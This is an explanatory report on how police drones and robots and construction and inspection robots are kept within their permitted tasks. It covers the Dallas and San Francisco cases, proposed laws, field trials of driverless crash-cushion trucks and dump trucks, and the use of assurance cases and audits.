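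Cincinnati's police gave a practical reason for the growth. In 21% of cases, the drone's view let them cancel an officer's trip, for example because the cars in a reported collision had already left. This helped a force that was about 140 officers short. Screening calls this way also means that drones now fly to silent emergency calls and reports of objects in the road, as well as to serious crimes. To evaluate the change, the city would need to know whether any cancelled calls later turned out to need an officer, and what the drones recorded on the way.

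### Dallas, San Francisco and the use of force

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then barricaded himself in a building. Police attached explosives to a wheeled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and killed him. The American Civil Liberties Union of Florida describes this as the first use of deadly force by robot in the United States.

People used the Dallas robot for a task it was not built for. The robot did not malfunction or decide anything, and no usual geofence or software monitor would have prevented this use. A ban on buying armed robots would not have prevented it either, because the robot was unarmed when the department bought it. Only a rule on how officers may use a robot would have covered the case.

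The police have a strong argument for what they did. The man had already killed five people, and an assault by officers might have led to more deaths. The Dallas police chief said he saw no other option. The Policing Project, a policing research centre at New York University, explains that supporters of armed robots do not want to lose what they regard as a valuable tool. Nobody can list every future emergency, and an officer behind a wall has more time to think than one under fire.

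The Policing Project also describes a concern that distance may make officers more willing to harm a person they see on a screen. Weapons can misfire, and an intruder might take over the controls. The Policing Project also warns supporters that an unregulated attempt that went wrong could turn the public against all police robots, including those used for search and rescue.

In 2022, San Francisco's police sought permission to use robots for deadly force in extreme cases. A California law requires police forces to get local approval for military-style equipment, so the city's Board of Supervisors had to vote on the request in public. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but wanted the option of sending one with explosives when lives were at stake. Before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that equipment reserved for extreme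 circumstances tends to end up in everyday use, citing military drones flown over protests.

On 29 November 2022 the supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. A week later, after protests, they reversed the decision, prohibited police from using robots for deadly force for the time being, and sent the question back to a committee. The robots' permitted task expanded and then shrank again without any change to the robots themselves. Residents could see the change and object to it because the supervisors voted in public, whereas an internal police policy can change without such a vote.

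### Rules that would bind police

New York City's police department bans its officers from arming robots, but only under its own policy. In 2021 two council members introduced a bill that would have prohibited the department by law from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way likely to kill, according to Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021).

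In April 2026, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez proposed a new bill that would ban attempts or threats to use armed robots and any use of a robot that is likely to cause physical injury, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The NYPD replied that its robots are unarmed and that it sends them to critical incidents to preserve life. The ban on uses likely to cause injury would cover an improvised weapon like the one in Dallas. But the bill excludes drones, so officers could send explosives by air without violating it. If the council is concerned about officers making life-or-death decisions from a distance, it has little reason to treat ground robots and drones differently. The Policing Project's *Police Robots*, a proposed policy framework, covers both.

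Massachusetts has considered a broader law, the Responsible Robotics Act (Bill H.5444), which would prohibit people from making, selling or using robots equipped with weapons, and from using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain anyone. Police could still use robots in defined circumstances, such as bomb disposal or an emergency involving an imminent threat. They would need a warrant where constitutional protections apply, and would have to report periodically on their use of robots. Violators could face criminal penalties, and people harmed could sue. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* described the bill in July 2026, shortly before the formal legislative session was due to end on the 31st.

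The exception for imminent threats is the most important part of such a law for a police force. If the exception only allows officers to send in a robot with a camera or a telephone, a repeat of Dallas would be illegal. If it also allows force, the law would permit much the same action as in Dallas and mainly add paperwork afterwards. Legislators could make this clearer by stating which kinds of force the exception covers, which senior officer must approve it, and how soon the department must publish an account.

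The bill's rules on privacy may affect more people, because police use cameras every day and almost never use explosives. The ACLU of Massachusetts said that an earlier version would require a warrant for a robot to enter private property, except in urgent circumstances, and would make information on police use of robots available under public records law. A patrol robot that stays on the road would not need a warrant but could still film a garden from the street, so the state would need a separate rule for what the camera records.

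Other states differ on whether rules against weaponizing robots should apply to police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York State bill that would cover civilians and a stricter Montana proposal that would also cover local police.

Where no law applies, the manufacturer's terms may be the main restriction. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robot dogs and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does. Its competitor Ghost Robotics has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said in 2026 that he had been wrong to suggest the company would stop the military from arming its drones, and that it was misguided for a company to write such bans.

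In June, EFF responded that cities should not buy armed robots or drones and should restrict general-purpose ones from causing harm. In its article, which also appeared in Homeland Security News Wire as *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, EFF interprets Bry's remarks to mean that Skydio will not restrict any customer. His remarks don't establish that, because the interviewer had asked him about the military. But EFF is right that a city should not depend on a supplier's ethics, since the supplier can change its terms after the sale.

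EFF returned to the subject on 30 November 2026, when Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that lawmakers and residents across the United States are realising that they have no legal protection against police use of armed drones and robots.

### Comparing police use with its stated purpose

Police forces often publish figures on how useful a machine was, but these do not measure whether officers kept to its purpose. Orlando's police flew drones more than 900 times between October 2025 and June 2026. The drones arrived before officers 43% of the time and provided useful information in 92% of cases, according to Reyes, in *'Keep our community safe'*. The police chief said officers may use them only for crimes in progress. A flight over a lawful gathering would break that rule but could still count towards the 92% if it provided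 useful information.

An auditor could check the rule by matching each flight to an emergency call and asking whether officers had reason to believe at take-off that a crime was under way. The auditor should use the call record for this, because an officer who writes the reason afterwards already knows what the drone found. The flight path and video would show whether the drone went to the reported place and left when the incident ended.

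The auditor could check a random sample of the 900 flights. If a sample of 60 contained none outside the stated purpose, the true share would probably be below 5%, or 45 flights. If a sample of 300 contained none, the share would probably be below about 1%. The auditor should choose the flights, because a police force will tend to pick good examples, such as the Orlando flight that helped officers after a report of a stabbing.

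Public flight records would let residents do some of this themselves. The nearby city of St. Cloud lets people search for drone flights online. Orlando did not offer this in June, although its chief said it might later. A public log should leave out details that could identify a victim or endanger an investigation, but it can include the time, the general area and the type of call.

California's equipment law goes further by requiring police to report each year on how they used military-style equipment, including drones and ground robots, and for what purpose. The report must also cover complaints, the results of any internal audits and violations of the policy on using the equipment. Because the local governing body approves that policy first, residents can compare a year's use with limits that the police did not set alone. This comparison depends on honest records and on a policy specific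 enough that some uses would violate it. If a policy allowed robots for "public safety", police could truthfully report no violations no matter what the robots did.

Patrol robots on the ground need the same comparison, with a few additional records. In Hangzhou, an auditor would want records of the warnings that officers rejected and of every case in which a reminder led to a penalty. In Miami-Dade, the auditor would compare the car's routes with those the sheriff approved, and each search of its number plate records with the officer's stated reason. Both forces should also keep a dated list of new sensors, software functions and permitted uses.

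## Field evidence from construction and infrastructure robots

A truck carrying a large crash cushion, called a truck-mounted attenuator, often follows road crews that paint lines or sweep debris. If a driver fails to notice the crew, the car hits the cushion instead of the workers, but the truck's driver may be hurt. Several American states have therefore tried trucks that follow the crew with nobody inside. The task is narrow, since the truck only has to follow one other vehicle. State agencies have published more about the faults of these trucks than police forces have about those of their patrol robots.

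### California's crash-cushion truck

Caltrans, California's transport department, tested one of these trucks on public roads in Imperial County. A person drives a leader vehicle, and the truck follows it using satellite positioning, a radio link between the two vehicles and a laser scanner that detects obstacles. Torick, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Caltrans Field Trials of the Intelligent Truck-Mounted Attenuator (ITMA)* that the system worked for more than 650 miles and 110 hours without an incident the crew could not recover from. Their research centre at the University of California, Davis upgraded the vehicles, trained the crews and helped with repairs, so they were not independent evaluators, but they describe many faults in detail.

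The truck has two kinds of stop. An "A-Stop", which the software or a person can trigger, halts the truck until someone clears the stop from a screen in the leader vehicle. An "E-Stop", triggered by a red button on either vehicle, also shuts down the engine, and the crew must then repeat the start-up procedure. Stopping suits a truck designed to be hit, but if the crew drives on without noticing that the truck has stopped, they lose the protection of its cushion.

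Many of the recorded stops happened when there was no obstacle. In August 2023 the truck stopped several times during sweeping, probably because dust had reached the scanner, and the stops ended after someone cleaned the lens. It also stopped repeatedly at dips in the road. The researchers angled the scanner slightly upwards, confirmed that it could still detect an average adult at 100 feet, and drove the same section three times without a false stop. Three passes are too few to rule out frequent false stops, since a truck that stopped falsely on 63% of passes would still have a 5% chance of completing all three without one. Angling the scanner upwards might also make it worse at detecting something low, such as a person lying on the road, so operators who make a similar adjustment should test for that.

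The truck clearly left its path once, under an overpass on a curved, gently sloping stretch of freeway. It strayed further than expected, and the safety operator inside stopped it and drove it clear by hand. Bridges can block satellite signals, and the truck then has to estimate its position from its own movement (dead reckoning). An initial heading error of one degree puts it about 1 m off its line after 60 m. Caltrans responded by leaving that stretch out of later trials.

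A person in the leader vehicle would have had to notice the same error on a screen. The original display showed a small image from the back of the leader vehicle and did not show the traffic beyond the truck. Before the road trials, the researchers added a 10-inch monitor with three camera views.

On 13 March 2024 the state transportation agency approved work with nobody in the truck. A week earlier, the truck's brake pedal had failed to release, and the supplier did not fix the fault until June, on its second attempt. Driverless work on open roads did not begin until 8 August, so the truck was repaired before then. An auditor would need the repair records as well as the approval letter to establish this.

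Updates also caused problems. In March 2024 the team validated changes to the system, found new errors during training the next day, and had a fix by the day after. In June 2025 the supplier changed the laser system to improve its detection of bridges and overhead signs, but at first the change produced more false detections and larger drifts during dead reckoning. After two days of tests and adjustments, the truck detected 26 of 27 overhead structures. The 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is about 84%, which may be too high because the engineers adjusted the settings using runs on the same roads.

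Torick and colleagues do not separate the driverless miles from those with a person in the truck, or give a total number of stops. If nothing irrecoverable happened in 110 hours, the upper limit on the rate, by the rule of three, is about one such incident every 37 hours. A table of every stop, with its cause and whether a person or the software triggered it, would be more useful than the total distance.

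Caltrans is now widening the task. *Field Trials of the Intelligent Truck-Mounted Attenuator* (Caltrans, 2026) describes a project that runs until June 2028 and will test a portable system with visual navigation, using different leader vehicles, in another district and in more varied traffic. The 650 miles in Imperial County are weak evidence of how a truck that navigates differently will perform on busier roads. Caltrans has sensibly commissioned a new test plan and new training instead of relying on the old results.

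### Minnesota, Colorado and Virginia

Minnesota had less success. After four summers of testing in work zones, the equipment was still not reliable enough to run without a safety driver, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *ATMA Project Summary* (2025). Vibration caused numerous failures, and the truck was better at following steadily than at starting, relocating or finishing a job.

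MnDOT at first gave the equipment to maintenance crews to test alongside their ordinary work, and problems often did not reach anyone who could resolve them quickly. In later seasons MnDOT assigned staff to the truck full time, told them to document problems and let them work directly with the supplier. The truck then operated far more, and the agency understood its faults better. An operator that counts scope violations could have the same difficulty, because a crew with no time to report violations will record few of them, and the low count could be mistaken for good compliance.

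In October 2025, Roads & Bridges' *Colorado Deploys Self-Driving Crash Trucks to Protect Highway Workers* (2025) described how Colorado deployed trucks that had previously needed someone in the cab. A year earlier, the National Academies' *Automated Applications for Infrastructure Owner-Operator Fleets* (2024) had found only one study of Colorado's trucks. Guidance is also scarce, according to the *ATMA Deployment Toolkit* (2026), a planning guide for state agencies.

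Virginia has written many of the truck's limits into law. The Code of Virginia's *Autonomous truck-mounted attenuators; deployment in mobile work zones; pilot program authorized* (2026) allows a pilot programme until the end of 2031 in work zones that move at no more than 25 mph. The truck must follow a leader vehicle. A remote operator must monitor it continuously and be able to see its surroundings, adjust its path and stop it. A person must drive it to and from the work zone. The state's transport department must approve the test plan and results before a truck joins the programme, and must report to legislators every year.

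An inspector could check most of those limits from a log of speed, position and driving mode. The law does not specify what the truck should do if the remote operator loses the video link, so the department would have to settle that in its test plan. The law also sets no limits on weather or on keeping the video. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Autonomous Truck Mounted Attenuator (ATMA)* describes a truck that can follow at up to 35 mph without satellite positioning. That is above the law's speed limit, so something would have to restrict the truck's speed.

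### Dump trucks at a Japanese dam

At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, one controller can run up to seven driverless dump trucks. The trucks carry a mixture of cement, sand and gravel from loading equipment on top of the unfinished dam to driverless bulldozers, which spread it. Each truck weighs 44.6 tonnes empty and reverses up to 600 m to the unloading point to avoid turning round. 石川, 高木 and colleagues (2024) work for the contractor Kajima, which developed the system, and describe it in *CSG ダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム*.

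The software gives the trucks a travel area that excludes places where other crews are working, such as the dam's outer concrete. It also surrounds each truck with a safety margin and predicts where the truck will be in a few seconds. If the margin at that position would overlap with another truck's, the software slows or stops the truck. Where routes cross, only one truck may pass at a time.

The loading equipment blocked the satellite signal. Position errors grew from at most 2 cm to between 30 cm and 3 m, and the measured heading sometimes jumped by as much as 30 degrees. Kajima's engineers therefore had the trucks use dead reckoning, which estimates position and heading from speed and rate of turn. They allowed it only on short, straight movements near the equipment at no more than 10 km/h, so they did not have to prove that it worked everywhere. In a test under the most obstructed loading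 point, the truck stayed within about 16 cm of its line and stopped 80 cm short of its target, inside the 1 m allowance.

The trucks worked for a total of three and a half months without colliding with one another. They ran for at most about four hours a day and carried at most 47 loads a day, or about 5,000 loads in all. Kajima measured the results itself and gave no count of stops or human interventions. The dam's surface is flat, and 石川 and colleagues expect other sites to need new controls for slopes and for passing on hairpin bends. The record at Naruse therefore would not justify using the same trucks on a hillside.

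### What companies report

Private contractors usually publish less. Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced in August that its excavators were working with nobody in the cab on American construction sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada. A site manager sets the initial plan, and a learned model controls the digging. The announcement does not include figures for hours worked, stops, interventions or accidents. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* gives the volume of earth moved in an earlier deployment, but that figure does not show whether the excavators stayed within their limits.

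A driverless roller compacted soil for 30 days on an airport extension in Austin, Texas. The contractor reported no accidents, according to Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver*, but 30 days is too short to rule out a rate of nearly one accident every ten days.

The largest figure comes from a quarry in Virginia, where Caterpillar's driverless trucks had "safely" hauled more than 2 million tons of material by January 2026, according to *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES* (Waldschmidt, 2026). That is roughly 20,000 full loads for 100-ton trucks. If "safely" means that no truck hit anything, this would be strong evidence of a low collision rate at that quarry. But it may mean only that nobody was hurt, in which case the trucks could have left their routes many times.

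| Deployment | Task and place | Supervision | Work reported | Stops and accidents reported | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Follow road crews, mainly on rural highways | Person in the truck, later in the leader vehicle | Over 650 miles and 110 hours | Individual stops but no total; no irrecoverable incident | University research centre working with Caltrans |
| Minnesota | Follow road crews in work zones | Safety driver | Four summers | Numerous equipment failures | State transport department |
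| Naruse Dam | Carry material across a flat surface | One controller for up to seven trucks | 3.5 months in total | No collisions between trucks | Kajima, the contractor |
| Bedrock excavators | Dig on construction sites | Site manager sets the plan | No hours given | None given | Bedrock, the supplier |
| Austin roller | Compact soil on a 30-acre site | Nobody at the wheel | 30 days | No accidents | The contractor |
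| Virginia quarry | Haul stone | Staff manage the fleet | Over 2 million tons | "Safely", without counts | Caterpillar, the manufacturer |

None of these accounts describes an accident, so they contain no investigator's findings for other operators to learn from. Records of stops and near misses would be especially valuable for this reason, and a public agency could require them in its contract.

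### How a site keeps machines inside their limits

The current edition of ISO 17757, the international standard for these machines, is *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines and for the systems and infrastructure they work with, including hardware and software, and gives guidance on using them safely. A contractor therefore has to consider the radio network and the control-room software as well as the excavator.

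According to BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining*, ISO 17757 does not cover remote control, which has its own standard, or automated features limited to one function. An excavator that digs a trench by itself would fall under ISO 17757, but a depth limiter on an excavator with a driver probably would not, even though both might use the same digital map.

*建設機械施工の自動化・自律化について*, from Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT), describes a marked area that people may not enter while the machines work. A watcher stands outside it with an emergency stop button, and sensors on the machine detect people and objects. The machine also stops if its measured position leaves the permitted area or if the radio link fails. The ministry planned to start with simple sites that the public cannot reach, such as those in the mountains, and move to more complicated ones later. It issued its first safety rules,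 *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0*, in March 2024 and then chose four projects to try them on, including work at Naruse, according to MLIT's *本年度の取り組みについて*.

Bedrock says its excavators need no barriers and can work alongside other equipment because they stop when a person or unauthorised object comes too close and wait until the area is clear. This is more practical than an empty zone on a crowded site where crews cannot stay away for hours. But everyone nearby then depends on the sensors for protection, whereas with an empty zone the sensors matter only after someone has crossed the boundary.

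MLIT's *建設機械施工の自動化・遠隔化に係る現場検証 検証概要* describes a Japanese field test of a remotely controlled excavator. When the excavator swings or reverses, it stops if it detects a person in a safety vest. Its sensors cover only the sides and rear, to a distance of about 2.5 m and at heights between 0.6 m and 1.8 m. They might miss a worker who kneels to check a pipe joint or takes off a vest in hot weather. Radio tags could help detect workers the sensors miss, but a visitor without a tag would still depend on the sensors or the watcher.

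An automatic restart creates another danger. Suppose an excavator stops because a worker walks towards it, and the worker then climbs down into the trench beside it. If the sensors no longer detect the worker, the software may treat the area as clear and restart the machine. A site could require someone to confirm that everyone has left before the machine moves again. That would delay work after every false stop, so managers would be tempted to drop the rule if dust often stopped the machine.

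### When the map is wrong

Construction changes the place where the robot works, so a road that was clear on Monday may have a trench across it on Tuesday. *Robotics Under Construction* (2025), which presents a driverless carrier for moving materials, lists changing terrain as a challenge and states that the system does not yet adapt to changes in its surroundings.

Suppose a site moves the boundary of its machine zone on each of its 250 working days a year, and someone forgets to update the digital map once in every hundred moves. On two or three days a year, the excavator will work to the wrong boundary, and its monitor will register no violation.

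The Japanese excavator test included one way around this problem. A laser scanner detected reflective cones around the work area, and the system was set to stop about 2.5 m before them. Workers who move the cones also move the machine's limit, so they don't have to update a separate map. But the testers found that the reflectors needed a larger surface and careful positioning, and a passing lorry could knock over a cone and open a gap. A site could use both methods and stop work whenever the cones and the map don't match.

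Digital dig limits depend even more on the map, because neither the machine nor its supervisor can see underground. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *HD현대사이트솔루션, 무인 자율 굴착기 첫 인도* describes a driverless excavator assigned to an earthwork in Switzerland 3 m deep, 12 m wide and 1 km long. Those dimensions make it easy to check whether the machine dug in the wrong place. But if the site's records omitted a gas pipe 1.5 m down, the excavator could break it without exceeding those limits.

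An excavator that tracks its bucket's position to within 2 cm can still hit a pipe that lies half a metre from its mapped position. A sensor that detects unusual resistance may react only after the bucket has touched the pipe. The contractor needs people to locate buried services and dig trial holes by hand, and the software can then block digging in any section that nobody has signed off.

Radio failures are easier to detect but not always easy to diagnose. During sweeping in September 2024, the California truck began to behave abnormally, though the crew could keep working. The crew reported the problem on 9 September, and researchers traced it to a failed radio between the vehicles. They replaced the radio two weeks after the report and confirmed the next day that the truck worked normally.

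A link that weakens can be harder to handle than one that fails completely, because some messages still arrive. Engineers can have the machine stop if it receives no fresh message within a set time. The truck averaged about 13 mph in its first sweeping trials, so with a one-second limit it would travel about 6 m before it began to brake.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a mine drone-inspection project in which the drone retraces its path and lands safely after a failure such as signal loss, since stopping is a poor response in a mine. The engineers worked without satellite positioning and had to consider collisions, fire and explosion. Retracing the path works only if it is still clear, so on an active site the drone needs to keep detecting obstacles on the way back.

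### When a robot stays in scope but misses a crack

A robot that alters a structure can cause damage as soon as it makes a mistake. An excavator may cut a cable, and a roller may crush a drain. An inspection robot usually does its greatest harm later, when people act on its results. If it misses a crack in a bridge, the owner may postpone a repair, even though the robot followed its route, kept its distance and collected only the images it was assigned.

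Scope checks will not catch that failure, so the owner also needs to know how often the robot detects defects of a given size. Suppose a city sends a crawler through 1,000 sections of sewer, 50 of which have serious cracks. If the crawler finds 80% of them and raises no false alarms, it will report 40, and the city's records will show the other 960 sections as sound, including the 10 with cracks it missed.

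To find cracks the crawler missed, workers would have to examine a random sample of the 960 sections that passed, since checking the 40 reported cracks would not reveal any misses. They would need to check about 250 sections to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed crack. Running the crawler through old pipes with known damage would be cheaper. If it found 48 of 60 known cracks, the city could estimate that its detection rate was between about 68% and 89%, at least for similar pipes and cracks.

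The detection rate should affect how often the city inspects. Suppose a crack takes six years to grow from detectable to dangerous. With an inspection every two years, the crawler has three chances to find it. If each inspection independently misses 20% of cracks, all three will miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the city starts inspecting every three years because recent results look good, the crawler will have two chances and miss 4%, five times as many.

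Repeated inspections help much less if the crawler misses the same cracks every time. If grease always hides the same 1 crack in 10 from its camera, at least 10% will remain undetected no matter how often it returns. The city would then do better to clean the pipe or use another kind of sensor than to pay for more visits.

Scope records still help people judge the results. Suppose a drone photographs a bridge from 2 m away, and each pixel covers 0.2 mm of concrete. At 5 m, each pixel covers 0.5 mm, so a 0.3 mm crack goes from being wider than a pixel to being narrower than one. If the flight log shows that wind kept the drone 5 m away, the owner should not assume the concrete is sound because no cracks are visible. The drone therefore needs a maximum distance for image quality as well as a minimum for avoiding collisions, and on a windy day there may be no distance that satisfies both.

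### An underwater vehicle that follows a pipe

Some inspection robots rely on a learned component to detect the object they follow. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes one, an underwater vehicle built on the low-cost BlueROV platform that must follow a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. The vehicle has no satellite positioning, limited communication with people and slow sensor updates, and currents push it off course. A person supervises the mission but does not steer.

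The learned component is a set of neural networks that perform semantic segmentation on sonar images, assigning each part of an image to a category such as pipe or seabed. The vehicle uses the result to locate the pipe and plan its next movement.

The engineers divided the design into sensing, perception, planning, control and the motors, and added components to estimate the surroundings and maintain a model of the world. They managed the mission plan with behaviour trees, which arrange tasks and conditions in branches so that the software can, for instance, abandon an inspection when the battery runs low. Other components handled faults and monitored the vehicle during the mission.

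They also divided the safety argument into parts. They used a bowtie diagram, which places a dangerous event, such as losing track of the pipe, between its possible causes and its consequences, and shows the safeguards that block each path. They then drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, where a broad safety claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence. If someone replaces the sonar, reviewers can use this diagram to find which claims need new evidence.

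The engineers verified the neural networks and parts of the complete control loop. Verifying a network often means proving that small changes to an input cannot change the output harmfully. For example, a proof might show that a limited amount of sonar noise never makes the software fail to detect a pipe in a given image, but it would not show that the network recognises a pipe half buried in silt if the analysis included no similar image.

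For the moving vehicle, they used online reachability, which repeatedly calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the next few moments. Suppose the sonar updates every two seconds, the current may push the vehicle sideways at up to 0.3 m/s, and its position is uncertain by 0.5 m. Before the next update, the vehicle could be up to 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 m from where the software expects, so it should stay at least that far from any obstacle, plus the distance it needs to turn or stop. The result depends on the assumed current. The workshop report lists uncertainty about the surroundings and the vehicle's incomplete view of them as open problems.

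An error by the networks could also take the vehicle off its task without any sign in its own records. If they misidentified a neighbouring pipe as the assigned one, the vehicle might follow it perfectly, avoid every obstacle and return with clear images of the wrong pipe. A monitor that used the same sonar results would also show the vehicle on course.

The owner could compare the vehicle's estimated position with a surveyed map of the pipe, but this check becomes less reliable as the vehicle travels farther. If dead reckoning drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, the estimate may be wrong by 4 m after 400 m, and from that point the check could not reliably distinguish two pipes 4 m apart. The owner might place sonar markers less than 400 m apart along the assigned pipe and have the vehicle turn back if it fails to find the next one.

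## How an operator can assemble the evidence and check it over time

A highway agency that buys the motorway robot may have a proof from the supplier, a monitor's specification, trial results, an approval letter and repair records. None of these alone shows that the robot stays within its scope. An assurance case combines them in a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

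### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a claim that could be disproved. An argument connects the claim to evidence, such as test results, and the context lists the conditions under which the argument holds. A good case also records known doubts, which some engineers call defeaters.

Suppose the agency claims that the robot always stops before the end of its 2 km stretch. It argues that the monitor triggers a stop at the 1,980 m mark and that the robot needs less than the remaining 20 m to stop. The evidence is a set of brake tests, and the context includes a top speed of 5 m/s and the tyres used in the tests. On a dry road the robot needs 9.75 m, so the claim appears to hold with 10.25 m to spare.

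The scope table keeps the robot in when it rains, but the road may stay wet for an hour afterwards. On a wet road the robot needs 16 m to stop, plus up to 5 m if its position updates only once a second. That makes up to 21 m, so the claim is false in a situation the agency had not ruled out. The agency can move the trigger back to 1,975 m. It should keep both the doubt and the answer in the case, because an engineer who later fits a different receiver will need to know about the doubt.

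UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, centres on a safety case. Developers have to write the argument that their product is safe, work through long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and submit the result to an independent assessor. The standard sets no minimum performance for braking or detection. UL wrote it mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so an agency with a supervised robot would borrow from it rather than comply with it.

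The standard's safety performance indicators are useful to an operator. Each is a measurement with a threshold attached to a particular claim. For example, if the robot takes more than 16 m to stop in a monthly wet-road test, the agency has to reconsider its claim about the end of the stretch, even though the robot has never left the stretch.

The University of York has published two guides to writing these arguments. AMLAS (2021) covers components that learn from data. Developers who follow it must argue that their training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the motorway robot, that would mean including images of stopped cars in low winter sun as well as at noon. SACE (2022) covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings and includes a stage on operation outside the intended context. Both guides are about safety, so an agency that follows them would still have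 to write its own arguments about number plates and authority.

### A case for the motorway robot

The agency's top claim might be that the robot, with software version 4.2 and a supervisor in the control room, violates its scope less than once in 10,000 daylight missions on the closed hard shoulder. At 10,000 missions a year, this allows less than one violation a year across all six parts of the scope.

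| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: the robot only drives, stops and reports | Filter on command types; log of every command | It may combine permitted commands into an odd manoeuvre |
| Places: it stays on the 2 km stretch | Model checking; brake tests; trials with the satellite signal blocked | An untested cause may take it out, or a crew may reopen the shoulder |
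| Conditions: it patrols only in daylight and dry, clear weather | Light readings; weather reports | Fog may form between weather stations |
| People: it touches nobody | Braking tests with dummies | Someone may lie on the ground or step out from behind a car |
| Data: it deletes number plates after 24 hours | Deletion records; searches of backup copies | Staff may look up a plate without a proper reason |
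| Authority: it gives no orders | Filter on messages; video of drivers' reactions | Drivers may treat its presence as an order |

The agency can quantify some of these. The earlier calculation gave about 0.2 boundary violations a year with a separate sensor that works in fog, which is a fifth of the allowance. That figure depends on how often fog occurs, which the agency can measure.

The authority claim has the weakest support because it depends on how drivers react. Suppose the agency counts it as a violation when a driver obeys the robot, the robot passes 500 stopped vehicles a year, and reviewers watch video of 300 of these encounters without finding a violation. By the rule of three, up to 1% of encounters, or five a year, could still involve one. To lower that limit to one a year, the reviewers would need to watch about 1,500 encounters, or three years of patrols, without finding a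 violation.

The agency therefore cannot yet support its top claim. It could accept a higher violation rate for the first year, or leave drivers' reactions out of the claim and say so openly.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging evidence from bounded tests, sets the rule that a deployment claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Averaging would hide the weakness. If the agency were 99% sure of five sub-claims and 50% sure of the sixth, the average would be about 91%, but the agency could be at most 50% sure of the deployment claim, which needs all six.

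The rule gives only an upper limit. If the agency is 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims, it can be at most 95% sure that all six are true. If the sub-claims are independent, its confidence falls to 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If at most one sub-claim can be false, it falls to 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70%.

### Graded levels of trustworthiness

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes six levels for grading such claims.

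| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim yet, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, under continuous supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with runtime monitoring and timely human help |
| T3 | A whole task in validated conditions, with the robot detecting when it needs help |
| T4 | Several tasks, with the robot handling foreseeable failures without immediate help |
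| T5 | A claim that the operator keeps valid while tasks, software and conditions change |

Like any claim in the survey, a level applies only to the stated software version, task, body, setting, authority and evidence. The motorway robot could be T3 on the hard shoulder and T0 in the service area, so a supplier could not truthfully advertise it as "a T3 robot".

The survey assesses capability, safety, the dependability of the whole system, the evidence and how the operator governs the robot's use. Its levels follow a weakest-link rule too, so a robot that drives well still gets a low level if nobody controls its software updates. A robot can also lose a level when evidence expires, monitoring becomes unavailable or an incident remains unresolved.

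The survey leaves numerical thresholds to each field, so two agencies could give the same robot different levels. For now, an operator would do better to write its own thresholds into a contract than to require "T3". The operator could already use the survey's safe-success rate, the share of trials in which a robot completes its task without an unacceptable violation. In the earlier example of 100 test missions, the robot finished 95 but crossed its boundary on 7 of those, so its safe-success rate was 88%.

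### The Nimrod inquiry and the case against assurance cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

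Fuel in the Nimrod had most likely reached a hot-air pipe. The RAF had added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War, so the danger came partly from expanding what the aircraft did. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified in its part of the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

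In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued more broadly that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. The motorway agency could easily make the Nimrod mistake, since even a robot that breaks its limits about once a year will have some years without a breach.

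Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and, as far as possible, the work of the organisation's own staff. *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires authors to search for reasons why each claim might be false and to answer them. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that people already believed the Nimrod was safe before the document was written. Without a written argument, an outsider would have found that belief harder to challenge.

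These replies are reasonable, but researchers have little direct evidence that assurance cases make systems safer, whether or not the cases record doubts. An operator can reduce the bias by paying someone outside the project to argue that the robot leaves its scope, and giving that person access to the robot and its records.

### Acceptance tests and attempts to break the limits

Before the first patrol, the agency should repeat the supplier's most important tests on its own hard shoulder with the robot it has bought. Testers would measure stopping distances on dry and wet tarmac, block the satellite signal near each end of the shoulder, place a dummy on the ground and check that deleted number plates also disappear from backups. A week of tests would miss conditions that don't occur that week, such as low winter sun or worn brakes, so the agency should repeat some tests each season.

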